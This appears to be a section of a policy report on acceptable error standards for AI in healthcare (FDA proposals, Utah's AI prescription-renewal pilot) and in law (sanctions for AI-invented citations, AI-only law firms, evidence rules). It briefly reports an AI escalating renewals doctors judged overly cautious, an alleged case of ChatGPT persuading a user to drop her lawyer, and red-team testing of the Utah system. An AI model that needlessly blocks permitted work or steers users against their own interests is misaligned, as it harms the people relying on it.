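| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some dialects, accents or levels of literacy |
| Agentic | Acting safely through several steps | Unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human check |

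Scoring each element separately is more informative than giving a single exam score. An average could hide the fact that a chatbot with an excellent knowledge of drugs wrongly reassures a man with chest pain. The company would have to set its methods and pass marks before testing, and the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Another language model could do the grading if it were equally independent. The FDA is also wary of public benchmarks, because their questions may have been in the model's training data and may not resemble real patients.

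The second stage is clinical confirmation, which can take five forms. They are listed here from the least to the most demanding:

1. Retrospective evaluation: the product works through inputs from real past patients.
2. Shadow deployment: it runs alongside live care, but its output stays hidden from the people giving that care.
3. Standardised patients: trained actors present it with prepared cases.
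4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Prospective study: researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

These methods catch different errors. An old record covers only what the original doctor asked about, so it cannot show whether a chatbot would have asked the right question. An actor playing a patient can test this by mentioning black stools only when asked about bleeding. Shadow deployment uses real patients at little risk to them, but because staff do not see the output, it cannot show how a tired nurse would react to it. The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study.

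### The panel and the median clinician

For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests that a company might compare its device with an expert panel whose members agree on what good care requires, or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights. The device might then have to match or outperform the reference clinician.

The choice between a panel and the median clinician as the benchmark can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a panel agrees on the right response to 100 calls about chest pain, and the median clinician gives that response on 88 of them and the device on 90. The device passes if the median clinician's score is the pass mark. If the panel is the only benchmark, someone still has to decide whether disagreeing with it on ten calls is too many. But testers need a set of right answers to score the median clinician, and those will usually have to come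 from a panel, so in practice the FDA may need both.

A median standard is also lower than many clinicians want, including about half of the dermatologists in Partridge and colleagues' survey. About half of clinicians already do at least as well as the median, and their patients would gain nothing from a device that only matches it. Such a device may still help patients who would otherwise see no clinician.

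Lenz's more basic objection is that pass marks should follow from the requirements a company sets when it designs the device, and the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose output varies. She thinks the agency should have settled this before turning to risk and testing. The FDA also concedes that its forms of confirmation "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", meaning that the studies may be too small to show whether a device works, and it asks for advice on how large they should be. For now, a company has to propose its own error rate and find out from the reviewer whether it is good enough. That is uncomfortable for the company, but it means that an outsider judges the product before it reaches patients. The EU's AI Act does not require outside review for most of the uses listed in its Annex III.

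### Less certainty before sale

The FDA's most contentious question is whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after sale. The agency mentions three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for gradual changes in performance. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

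Innolitics strongly favours exchanging studies before sale for monitoring after it. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the product and one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid by companies that would save money under this arrangement, but its argument about versions is sound because the model inside a device may change after the study ends.

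Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through. The agency has said, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, that data collected after a product goes on sale could make up for some uncertainty beforehand, but in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She also says the new monitoring may require new legal powers. The American College of Physicians objects to relying on later checks for prescribing and wants independent evidence of safety before an AI prescribes on its own.

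The exchange moves part of the risk from investors to the first patients, who may not know that they are supplying the missing evidence. It seems easiest to defend in the low-risk corner of the grid. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a rash, the patient will probably notice within days and see a pharmacist, but a wrong order for a clot-dissolving drug can kill before anyone reviews a sample of cases.

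Monitoring also depends on the developer of the underlying model, who may update it without telling the device company. The FDA asks how companies could detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as options. The agency also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers would describe their training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for notifying customers of changes. It recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

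UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, welcomed the paper. He told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face either a patchwork of regulations or bad actors and a reaction against them. Utah's agreement is an early example of the separate rules that would make up such a patchwork.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI products. Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, asked to use AI to renew prescriptions, although state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah had waived these requirements and that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene.

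The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement*, signed in October 2025 despite its title, runs for 12 months with one possible extension. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that renewals began in December. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares this with records from Surescripts, a network with data on dispensed prescriptions, and its AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. The AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if everything fits its guidelines, and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, and both the patient and the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

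Schedule B of the agreement, which contains Doctronic's own proposal, divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Published accounts differ on what the first number counts. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* refers to 250 cases, and *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* to 250 renewals for each class of drug. The agreement refers to 250 patients, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum commentary. The agreement lists nine classes of drug, so a count by class would mean 2,250 reviewed renewals. If the count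 is 250 patients across 192 drugs, the AI could leave the first phase with hardly any reviewed cases for some of the more dangerous drugs.

Schedule B also requires Doctronic to measure, in the first phase, the share of requests that the AI approves, how often it agrees with the reviewing doctors, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and the third adds customer satisfaction and speed. Schedule B lists these measures as benchmarks but gives no number for any of them, so state officials must judge whether to let the AI proceed. They can also change the protocol in writing or end the pilot at any time.

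The third phase relies on small samples. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month, one of which is dangerous. Doctors who read a random 5% would see a dangerous one about once every 20 months. They would have a better chance if they focused on the riskier drugs.

The list leaves out injections and controlled substances, such as opioids, but the drugs on it still differ greatly. They include melatonin and vitamin E, as well as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. On the FDA's grid, these drugs would have the same level of activity but very different levels of consequence. The activity level would depend on the phase, since the AI is supervised in the first and nearly independent in the third. Utah's original agreement set the same review schedule for all the drugs.

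### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its members wrote to the state to recommend suspending it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, it argued, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the recommendation in May.

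The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office said that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because licensed doctors were still reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the second phase would begin only after the AI had shown consistent safety in the first. They also offered to share data with the board, which has an advisory role. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the two sides later formed a joint working group.

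The reply fairly answers the charge of present danger but does little to address the board's main concern, an AI that decides without a doctor. The programme also seems to have suffered from the board's absence. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The board's chair, Alan Smith, a doctor and pharmacist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. Board members' public comments about particular drugs soon led the state to propose changes.

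### Comparing the AI with how renewals happen now

Critics also said Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record before renewing any prescription. The Surescripts data show which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but do not reliably show a recent blood test or a hospital doctor's note to stop one of those drugs. The AI office answered on 6 May 2026 by comparing the AI with ordinary practice.

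The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that a full record would support better decisions, but argues that many prescription renewals already happen without one. Emergency doctors may rely on Surescripts or on what the patient tells them. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Online clinics renew drugs for people whose earlier records they cannot see. Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, usually based on the pharmacy's own file. In the office's view, requiring a full record would hold the AI to a standard that several of these routes do not meet.

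This is the comparison with existing care that the previous section recommended, and the office acknowledges its weaknesses. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, while Doctronic's AI has only text. Past records are also most useful in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly serves. The office concedes that national data on how carefully doctors review each renewal are limited. It gives no error rate for any of the existing routes, so nobody can yet say whether the AI does better or worse. The comparison shows that existing practice often relies on little information, but it does not show that existing practice is safe.

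The office considered requiring a full record or a free video visit, only recommending them, or leaving the pilot as it was. It chose to recommend them and to record why patients decline. It rejected a requirement partly out of concern for access, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could therefore be valuable, but that estimate covers every cause of missed medicine, including cost, and the pilot has not yet shown how many missed doses it prevents.

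Another reason for the choice is harder to accept. The office says that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full record would add only modest safety. Yet the same memo names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both are on the list. It then goes on to propose these safeguards for other listed drugs:

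- Flecainide: removal from the list, along with similar heart rhythm drugs.
- Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel: questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about 90 days, and current laboratory results on file.
- Steroids such as prednisone: no automatic renewal of short courses, and regular visits for long-term users.
- Chlorthalidone, a diuretic: a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

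These proposals are much closer to the FDA's idea of matching scrutiny to consequences. They also suggest that for some drugs the critics were right about the missing information. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by July several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, had come off the list because of safety concerns.

The memo also covers who pays for mistakes. The agreement had preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. A company that pays for its errors has a stronger reason to find them, so liability is also a form of error standard, even though it sets no error rate.

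### The first results

About three months into the pilot, Utah had heard of no serious safety incidents. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public page by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reports that Doctronic rated none of the cases in which doctors disagreed with the AI above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

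Figures for the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages, shown below as approximate counts per 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' response | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew (72) | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Renew (72) | Neither approved | 2 |
| Escalate (28) | Doctor agreed | 19 |
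| Escalate (28) | Doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and either the first or the second agreed with 97%. The higher figure favors the AI because a second doctor looked at a case only when the first had not approved it, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have supported about 86% of the recommendations. The 97% also excludes escalated cases. When these are included, the first medical opinion matched the AI's decision in about 85% of requests, although many of the mismatches reflected excess caution.

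Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent review, which is sensible because the company wants to reach the next phase. Earlier, in January, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The source is probably a study cited in Schedule B of the agreement, in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. The January figure calls for even more caution, because two of the study's authors founded the company and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

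By October, Utah was extending the approach through pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Officials will therefore have to interpret agreement rates for several products.

### What agreement with a doctor measures

An agreement rate shows how often the AI and a doctor reach the same decision. It equals the AI's accuracy only if the doctor is always right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 renewal requests are unsafe. A doctor refuses 30 of these, approves the other 20 by mistake, and approves all 950 safe requests. Three hypothetical systems would compare with this doctor as follows.

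| System | Agreement with the doctor | Unsafe renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctor, mistakes included | 100% | 20 |
| Refuses every unsafe request and no others | 98% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 97% | 50 |

The perfect system scores lower than the copy, and only one percentage point higher than a system that does no checking. Doctronic's AI is very different from the system that does no checking, since it escalates more than a quarter of its requests. But a regulator couldn't learn this from the agreement rate alone, because when most requests are safe, a system that approves them all will usually agree with the doctor.

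Disagreement is ambiguous for the same reason. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, the AI and the clinicians gave different leading diagnoses in 19% of cases, and expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in about a third of those. A regulator who treated every mismatch as an AI error would have counted those cases against the AI. Utah grades each disagreement by its risk, which is better than using a bare percentage because it separates a dispute over paperwork from a missed haemorrhage. However, this method still can't detect errors on which the AI and the doctor agree.

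Errors shared by the AI and the doctor are the greater worry in Utah, because the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had collected. If the AI never asks a patient on apixaban about black stools, the doctor may see no sign of bleeding in the history and approve the renewal. The case then counts as a success because the AI and the doctor agree. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it, a problem the American College of Physicians (2026) raised in its letter to the medical board.

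Using agreement with doctors as a target could put some patients at risk. Doctors called 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would probably raise the agreement rate and spare patients some delay. It could also lead the AI to approve a few cases where the escalation seemed excessive only because the doctor had missed something.

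Agreement rates are still useful because they are available within days, whereas the harm from a bad renewal may take months to appear. A low rate would have been a good reason to stop the pilot early. The measure would be stronger if the doctor took a separate history and decided before seeing the AI's answer. The FDA's standardised patients would be better still on this point, because the testers write the case and know the right answer without relying on a doctor's judgement.

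The American College of Physicians wants evaluators to look for what an agreement rate leaves out: significant problems the AI missed, medication errors, wrongful approvals and refusals, and worse results for disadvantaged groups. It asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. Utah's figures support continuing the first phase, in which a doctor can still stop a bad renewal. They are weak evidence for removing that doctor, especially for drugs like apixaban, where a missed question can lead to a fatal bleed.

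## How courts and legal regulators treat errors

The FDA and Utah look at how a medical product performs over many cases, while courts deal with one filing at a time. If a lawyer cites ten cases and one of them does not exist, the judge will ask who signed the document and whether that person checked it, not how many citations were correct or how well the lawyer's software usually performs.

Before language models existed, lawyers in England and the United States already had to do competent work, avoid misleading the court and answer for their trainees' research. Courts have applied these duties to lawyers' use of AI instead of setting a standard for the software. A company can therefore sell lawyers a research tool without first proving to a regulator how often it is wrong, and lawyers are responsible for catching the tool's mistakes.

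### Five invented cases in a housing claim

The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde had asked Haringey, a London council, for temporary housing while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. His barrister, a trainee, wrote in his claim that the Housing Act "requires" councils to provide such housing, when the Act says only that they "may" provide it. She also cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the citation number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates.

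The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that he could not find the cases. The law centre instructing the barrister sent a reply she had drafted, which called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and did not explain them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and sent the matter to their regulators. Two senior judges then considered whether anyone was in contempt of court.

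According to their judgment, anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source before advising a client or addressing a court. Such sources include the National Archives' database of judgments, the government's database of legislation and the official law reports. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty. The judges did not think that careful prompting, such as telling the tool not to answer if it is unsure, would materially reduce the risk.

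The court never found out where the five cases came from. The barrister denied using AI tools, though she later said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, either of which would be contempt. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were open questions about her training and supervision. They referred her and the solicitor to their regulators, but cleared the paralegal, who had repeatedly asked for copies of the cases.

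At the same time, the judges dealt with an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The client had researched the law with AI and other online sources, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the application. The court referred this solicitor to his regulator as well.

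The penalty depends heavily on the lawyer's state of mind. A negligent lawyer can be ordered to pay the other side's wasted costs. Contempt, which carries up to two years in prison, requires the lawyer to know that the material is false or to have no honest belief that it is true. Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice is a crime punishable by up to life in prison. The judges added that public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

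### Real cases, false quotations

*United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, concerned errors that are harder to spot. A court-appointed lawyer was challenging an increase in his client's sentence for a leading role in drug trafficking. A member of his staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours before filing it. The file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious.

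The authorities that troubled the judges were all real, but the brief attributed three quotations to them that they do not contain. It also misdescribed two of the cases, saying, for example, that the court in *Washington* had reversed a similar sentence increase when it had upheld one. The judges ordered the lawyer to produce every authority from a commercial database and to explain who wrote the briefs and how he had checked them.

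The lawyer admitted the errors promptly and had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. The court still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and asked its chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. It held that lawyers must verify both their citations and the propositions they draw from them, even when a trusted supplier provides the tool.

The two decisions show why "check the citations" can mean very different amounts of work.

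| Error | Example | Would looking up the case catch it? | Would reading the case catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *El Gendi* | Yes | There is nothing to read |
| False quotation from a real case | *Farris* brief | No | Yes |
| Real case with its result reversed | *Washington* | No | Yes |
| Important case left out | Any brief | No | No, only fresh research would |

American courts agree that lawyers must verify AI-generated work but differ on how harshly to punish those who don't. The law firm Kegler Brown finds this pattern in *Farris* and a decision that another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, made four days earlier. Candour seems to matter, as it does in England. The Fifth Circuit (2026) penalised a lawyer both for failing to verify an AI-drafted brief and for not being forthcoming when the court asked about it. The number of errors also has some influence. According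 to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, the court that decided *Farris* had recently sanctioned two lawyers whose filings contained more than 24 fake citations, among other misconduct.

### Which errors count as misconduct

Legal regulators tolerate some errors, but they sort them by kind and seriousness instead of setting an acceptable error rate. *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Kumar* (2026) was the first case about a lawyer's use of AI to come before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which can end a solicitor's career. A foreign lawyer registered in England was facing charges because he had knowingly employed a man with no right to work. He used AI to write his defence, which contained wrong citations and cited cases for points they did not support. When the regulator asked him about these errors, his reply, also drafted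 by AI, contained more.

The tribunal asked whether competent and reputable solicitors would regard the conduct as serious enough to be professional misconduct. It found that citing non-existent cases and misstating the law met that test, but typographical errors in citations did not. The tribunal struck him off the register, but it was also dealing with his criminal conviction, so the outcome is a poor guide to the sanction for AI misuse alone.

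### What the count of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-hallucinated material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor. Most involve people representing themselves. Of the American decisions in the database, Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 465, more than twice the 2025 total.

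The rise does not prove that lawyers have become more careless, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. If that number also more than doubled, the share with errors may have stayed level or fallen. AI use is growing. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working temporarily at firms, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

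The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that no court mentioned in a decision, such as bad advice that led a client to settle or a false quotation that both the judge and the opponent overlooked. If judges start searching for fake citations, the count will rise even if lawyers file fewer of them. On the other hand, Charlotin includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it.

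The database also cannot show which tools make errors most often. In an October 2025 analysis for Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, Riana Pfefferkorn examined the database's cases involving lawyers. Half of the cases in which the court named the tool involved ChatGPT, but that may only be because lawyers used ChatGPT more than any other tool.

British counts have the same limits. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases on 28 October 2026. A separate search of published judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. These range from fictitious case law to a police officer asking Microsoft's Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian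 Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The total number of cases is therefore a poor measure of how much harm people suffered.

Lawyers can also cite fake cases without intending to use AI. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. Requiring lawyers to open every case they cite would prevent this error, whereas a firm's ban on chatbots would not.

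### How often legal research tools are wrong

In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested the big legal publishers' leading AI tools on about 200 questions with known answers. The tools searched legal databases before answering but still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it.

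Even the lower rate would be a serious problem in daily work. If each answer independently had a 17% chance of containing a hallucination, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one answer with a hallucination.

In a later test, in October 2025, the testing company Vals AI gave lawyers and AI tools the same legal research questions. ChatGPT scored 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. Specialist legal products were about as accurate as ChatGPT. These scores do not show that the hallucination rate has changed since the Stanford study, because the two tests used different questions and scoring, and an answer can lose marks for being incomplete even if nothing in it is invented. The Vals test is more than a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since, so a firm choosing a tool now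 should test the current version on its own kind of work.

On these figures, ChatGPT would pass the "better than humans" standard that some developers propose for medicine. But a judge who finds an invented case in a lawyer's filing will not accept the tool's average score as an excuse. The judge has some reason not to, because lawyers who research badly by hand usually miss or misread cases and rarely make them up.

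DK Law argues that better tools are more dangerous because people stop checking them. It doesn't measure this effect, but a hypothetical example shows how it could happen. Suppose an old tool gets 20 in every 100 citations wrong and a wary lawyer catches 95% of the errors, so one reaches the court. A new tool gets only 5 wrong, but the lawyer trusts it and catches half of them, so an average of 2.5 reach the court. Experiments on human oversight could test whether reviewers relax this much.

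### A law firm that runs on AI

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has also tried controlling errors in advance. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts and guides them through the small claims court up to trial. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the limit is £10,000 per debt, and the firm was considering expanding next into small housing disrepair claims.

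The SRA's main safeguard was to bar Garfield's system from proposing case law, the task most likely to produce an invented case. The system also needs the client's approval before taking any step, and the SRA sought assurances about how the firm would check the quality of its work, manage hallucinations, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work. If Garfield sends a defective claim, the SRA can pursue those solicitors as it would the partners of any other firm.

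This is closer to how regulators treat medical devices, because an outsider examined the product and narrowed its purpose before clients used it. But the SRA set no public error rate. Excluding case law makes sense for debt claims, which usually depend on an invoice and a contract, but it does not stop the system from miscalculating interest or misreading a date. A debtor without a lawyer might then pay a claim they could have defended. The public could judge Garfield's safety better from the number of such mistakes than from the absence of fake citations.

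After Garfield, the SRA also authorised LawFairy. *Future of law*, from the International Bar Association, discusses that decision and notes that Utah and Arizona have opened their legal markets to new kinds of provider. Housing disrepair would be a harder test than debt for any of these firms, since the parties may disagree about the state of a home and what the landlord had to do about it.

### Judges who use AI

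Judges can make the same mistakes as lawyers. In letters that US Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate admitted that their staff had used AI to draft faulty decisions. An intern in one office used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in the other used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both offices issued the drafts before the usual checks. The judges withdrew the decisions and said they had tightened their procedures.

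Judges face less personal liability for errors than lawyers do. The parties generally cannot sue a judge over a judicial decision, and the judge does not have to pay for the hours they spend exposing an error. They can ask for a correction or appeal, but a litigant without a lawyer may not realise that the judge has cited something false. Judges therefore depend more on their own procedures to catch errors.

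The English judiciary first issued guidance on AI to judges in December 2023. The April 2025 version, which the High Court summarised in *Ayinde*, tells judges to check any AI output before relying on it and to keep confidential information out of public tools. It calls AI a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify, and says that public chatbots do not produce convincing legal analysis. An October 2025 version kept the principle that judges are personally responsible for what they issue in their names. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, likewise tells users to verify AI output and warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI.

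### When the machine's output is the evidence

Judges cannot check a program's estimate of a car's speed from a video by looking it up, as they can with a citation. For evidence of this kind, American law already comes close to requiring an error rate. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied. Under *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's leading case on the subject, judges may consider a method's known or potential rate of error, although no fixed rate makes evidence inadmissible.

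The rules of evidence may leave a gap when a party presents a program's output without an expert whom the other side can question. In May 2025 the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close it. Under the wording that Bexis (2025) reproduces, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a witness.

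The proposal has stalled. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). In June 2026, the committee above it, which reviews all proposed federal court rules, sent the draft back for further study (Williams, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, Proskauer, 2026). The Justice Department had objected that Rule 702 already covers such evidence and that the new rule addresses speculative future needs (Williams, 2026). The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026 (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026).

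The delay matters little if the Justice Department is right that judges can already demand proof of reliability. But a party that can't afford an expert may struggle to challenge a program's output, and an explicit rule would require the side that wants to use the output to prove it is reliable.

### Can personal liability replace an error rate?

A lawyer could argue that ordinary legal work needs no numerical standard, because anyone with a good database can check in minutes whether a case exists. If a named lawyer must check every citation and is penalized for each false one, the court will get an equally accurate brief whether the tool is good or bad. A bad tool's output just takes the lawyer longer to check, so lawyers will buy better tools without a regulator setting a figure.

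This works well for invented cases, which a lawyer can check quickly and conclusively. It works less well for a misread judgment, and worst for an important case that the tool never found, because a lawyer who checks only the cases on the page has no reason to suspect that one is missing. The argument also depends on lawyers knowing how their tools fail. The lawyer in *Farris* told the court that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. Published error rates would have helped him decide how closely to check its draft, even if no court set a maximum rate.

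Liability also takes effect after the harm. Farris has to wait longer for his appeal because of his lawyer's errors. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case over a lawyer's false AI citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, but the money went to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Defenders of liability can reply that the threat of a penalty deters lawyers before they file. *Ayinde* supports this reply because the court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures and warned that courts would ask whether they had. It is unknown how many lawyers now check their citations because of such warnings. Pfefferkorn, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, thinks it might take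 a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

Checking a tool's answer may take more time than the tool saves. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to research a question by hand, and a tool produces an answer with 20 citations in a few minutes. Looking up each case takes two minutes, or 40 minutes in all. Reading each one properly takes 15 minutes, or five hours in all, as long as the research by hand. Software can do some of this work. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, for checking AI output against real court records. But if the lawyer saves time only by not reading the cases, the work of checking them falls to someone else. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations, Bloomberg Government reports.

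People without lawyers pose the hardest problem for the argument, because they have no professional licence to lose and account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database. Courts can still penalise them, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports at least 24 self-represented Americans whom courts had fined for litigating with AI. But punishing someone who does not know how to check makes little sense. The appendix to *Ayinde* describes a woman who cited nine decisions that did not exist in her appeal against a tax penalty. She had not known that she could look for them on free websites.

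One response is to make the software company liable instead. Bloomberg Government reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a settled disability claim. Another is Garfield's arrangement, in which the client has no separate lawyer but named solicitors are responsible for a narrow service. Where neither applies, no qualified person checks the tool's output before it reaches the court. Users in this position would benefit most from a tested limit on errors, but the duty in *Ayinde*, which binds only professionals, does not give them one.

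## What testing can and cannot prove

A limit on errors is useful only if somebody can show that a system stays within it. The evidence for this is called technical assurance, and it comes from tests, audits, monitoring and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

### What tests do well

A hospital can run 1,000 old messages through a triage chatbot overnight, repeat the test after every change to the chatbot, and compare the answers line by line. It can also change only one detail of a message, such as the patient's sex. These tests are harder to run on nurses, who would probably remember a message they had already seen.

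Researchers can ask a language model the same question 100 times and get a fresh answer each time, which they could not do with a doctor. This repetition is valuable because a model's answers vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), each model answered the same 90 prompts about 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers per model. A prompt that leads to a harmful answer once in 20 runs would pass a single test 95% of the time, but would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 runs.

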